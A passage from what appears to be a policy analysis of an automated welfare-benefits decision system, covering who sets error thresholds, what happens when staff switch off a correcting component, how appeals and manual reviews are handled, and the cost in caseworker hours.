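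| Repay applicants | the office | recovers the money from a supplier later if it can |

The supplier shouldn't set the threshold, because the right value depends on how much harm a missed payment does, and the supplier doesn't know this or bear the consequences. The head of benefits has a conflict of interest too, since a lower threshold may take more staff time, so somebody outside the department publishes the figures.

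Stopping the corrector should be easier than restarting it, but each day without it would add about 312 wrong decisions at the error rates assumed earlier. When a supervisor switches it off, the office should therefore hold back the letters that the trigger flags and check them by hand. At those rates, about 875 letters a day would need checking, which would take around 146 hours, a full day's work for 20 caseworkers. The office could manage that for one day but not for a week, so the head of benefits should have to decide by the next morning whether to roll back the corrector, repair it or continue without it.

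As in the shadow run, the person hearing an appeal should reach a view before seeing either component's decision. If the porter wins, the office should also search for other refusals with blurred payslips and scores just below the threshold, because most of those applicants won't have appealed.

The warehouse worker had no reason to appeal while the money was arriving, so only the random checks of final decisions could have caught his case early. He had reported his pay correctly, so the office has good reason to write off the 1,060 where national law permits. It should decide in advance whether to reclaim money in such cases.

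The limit is 45 approvals because each file takes ten minutes. If 150 proposals arrive and only one caseworker is on duty, 105 have to wait, and the primary model's approval stands in each case until someone examines the proposal. The father's renewal would most likely have been among the 105, and he would have kept his payment in the meantime.
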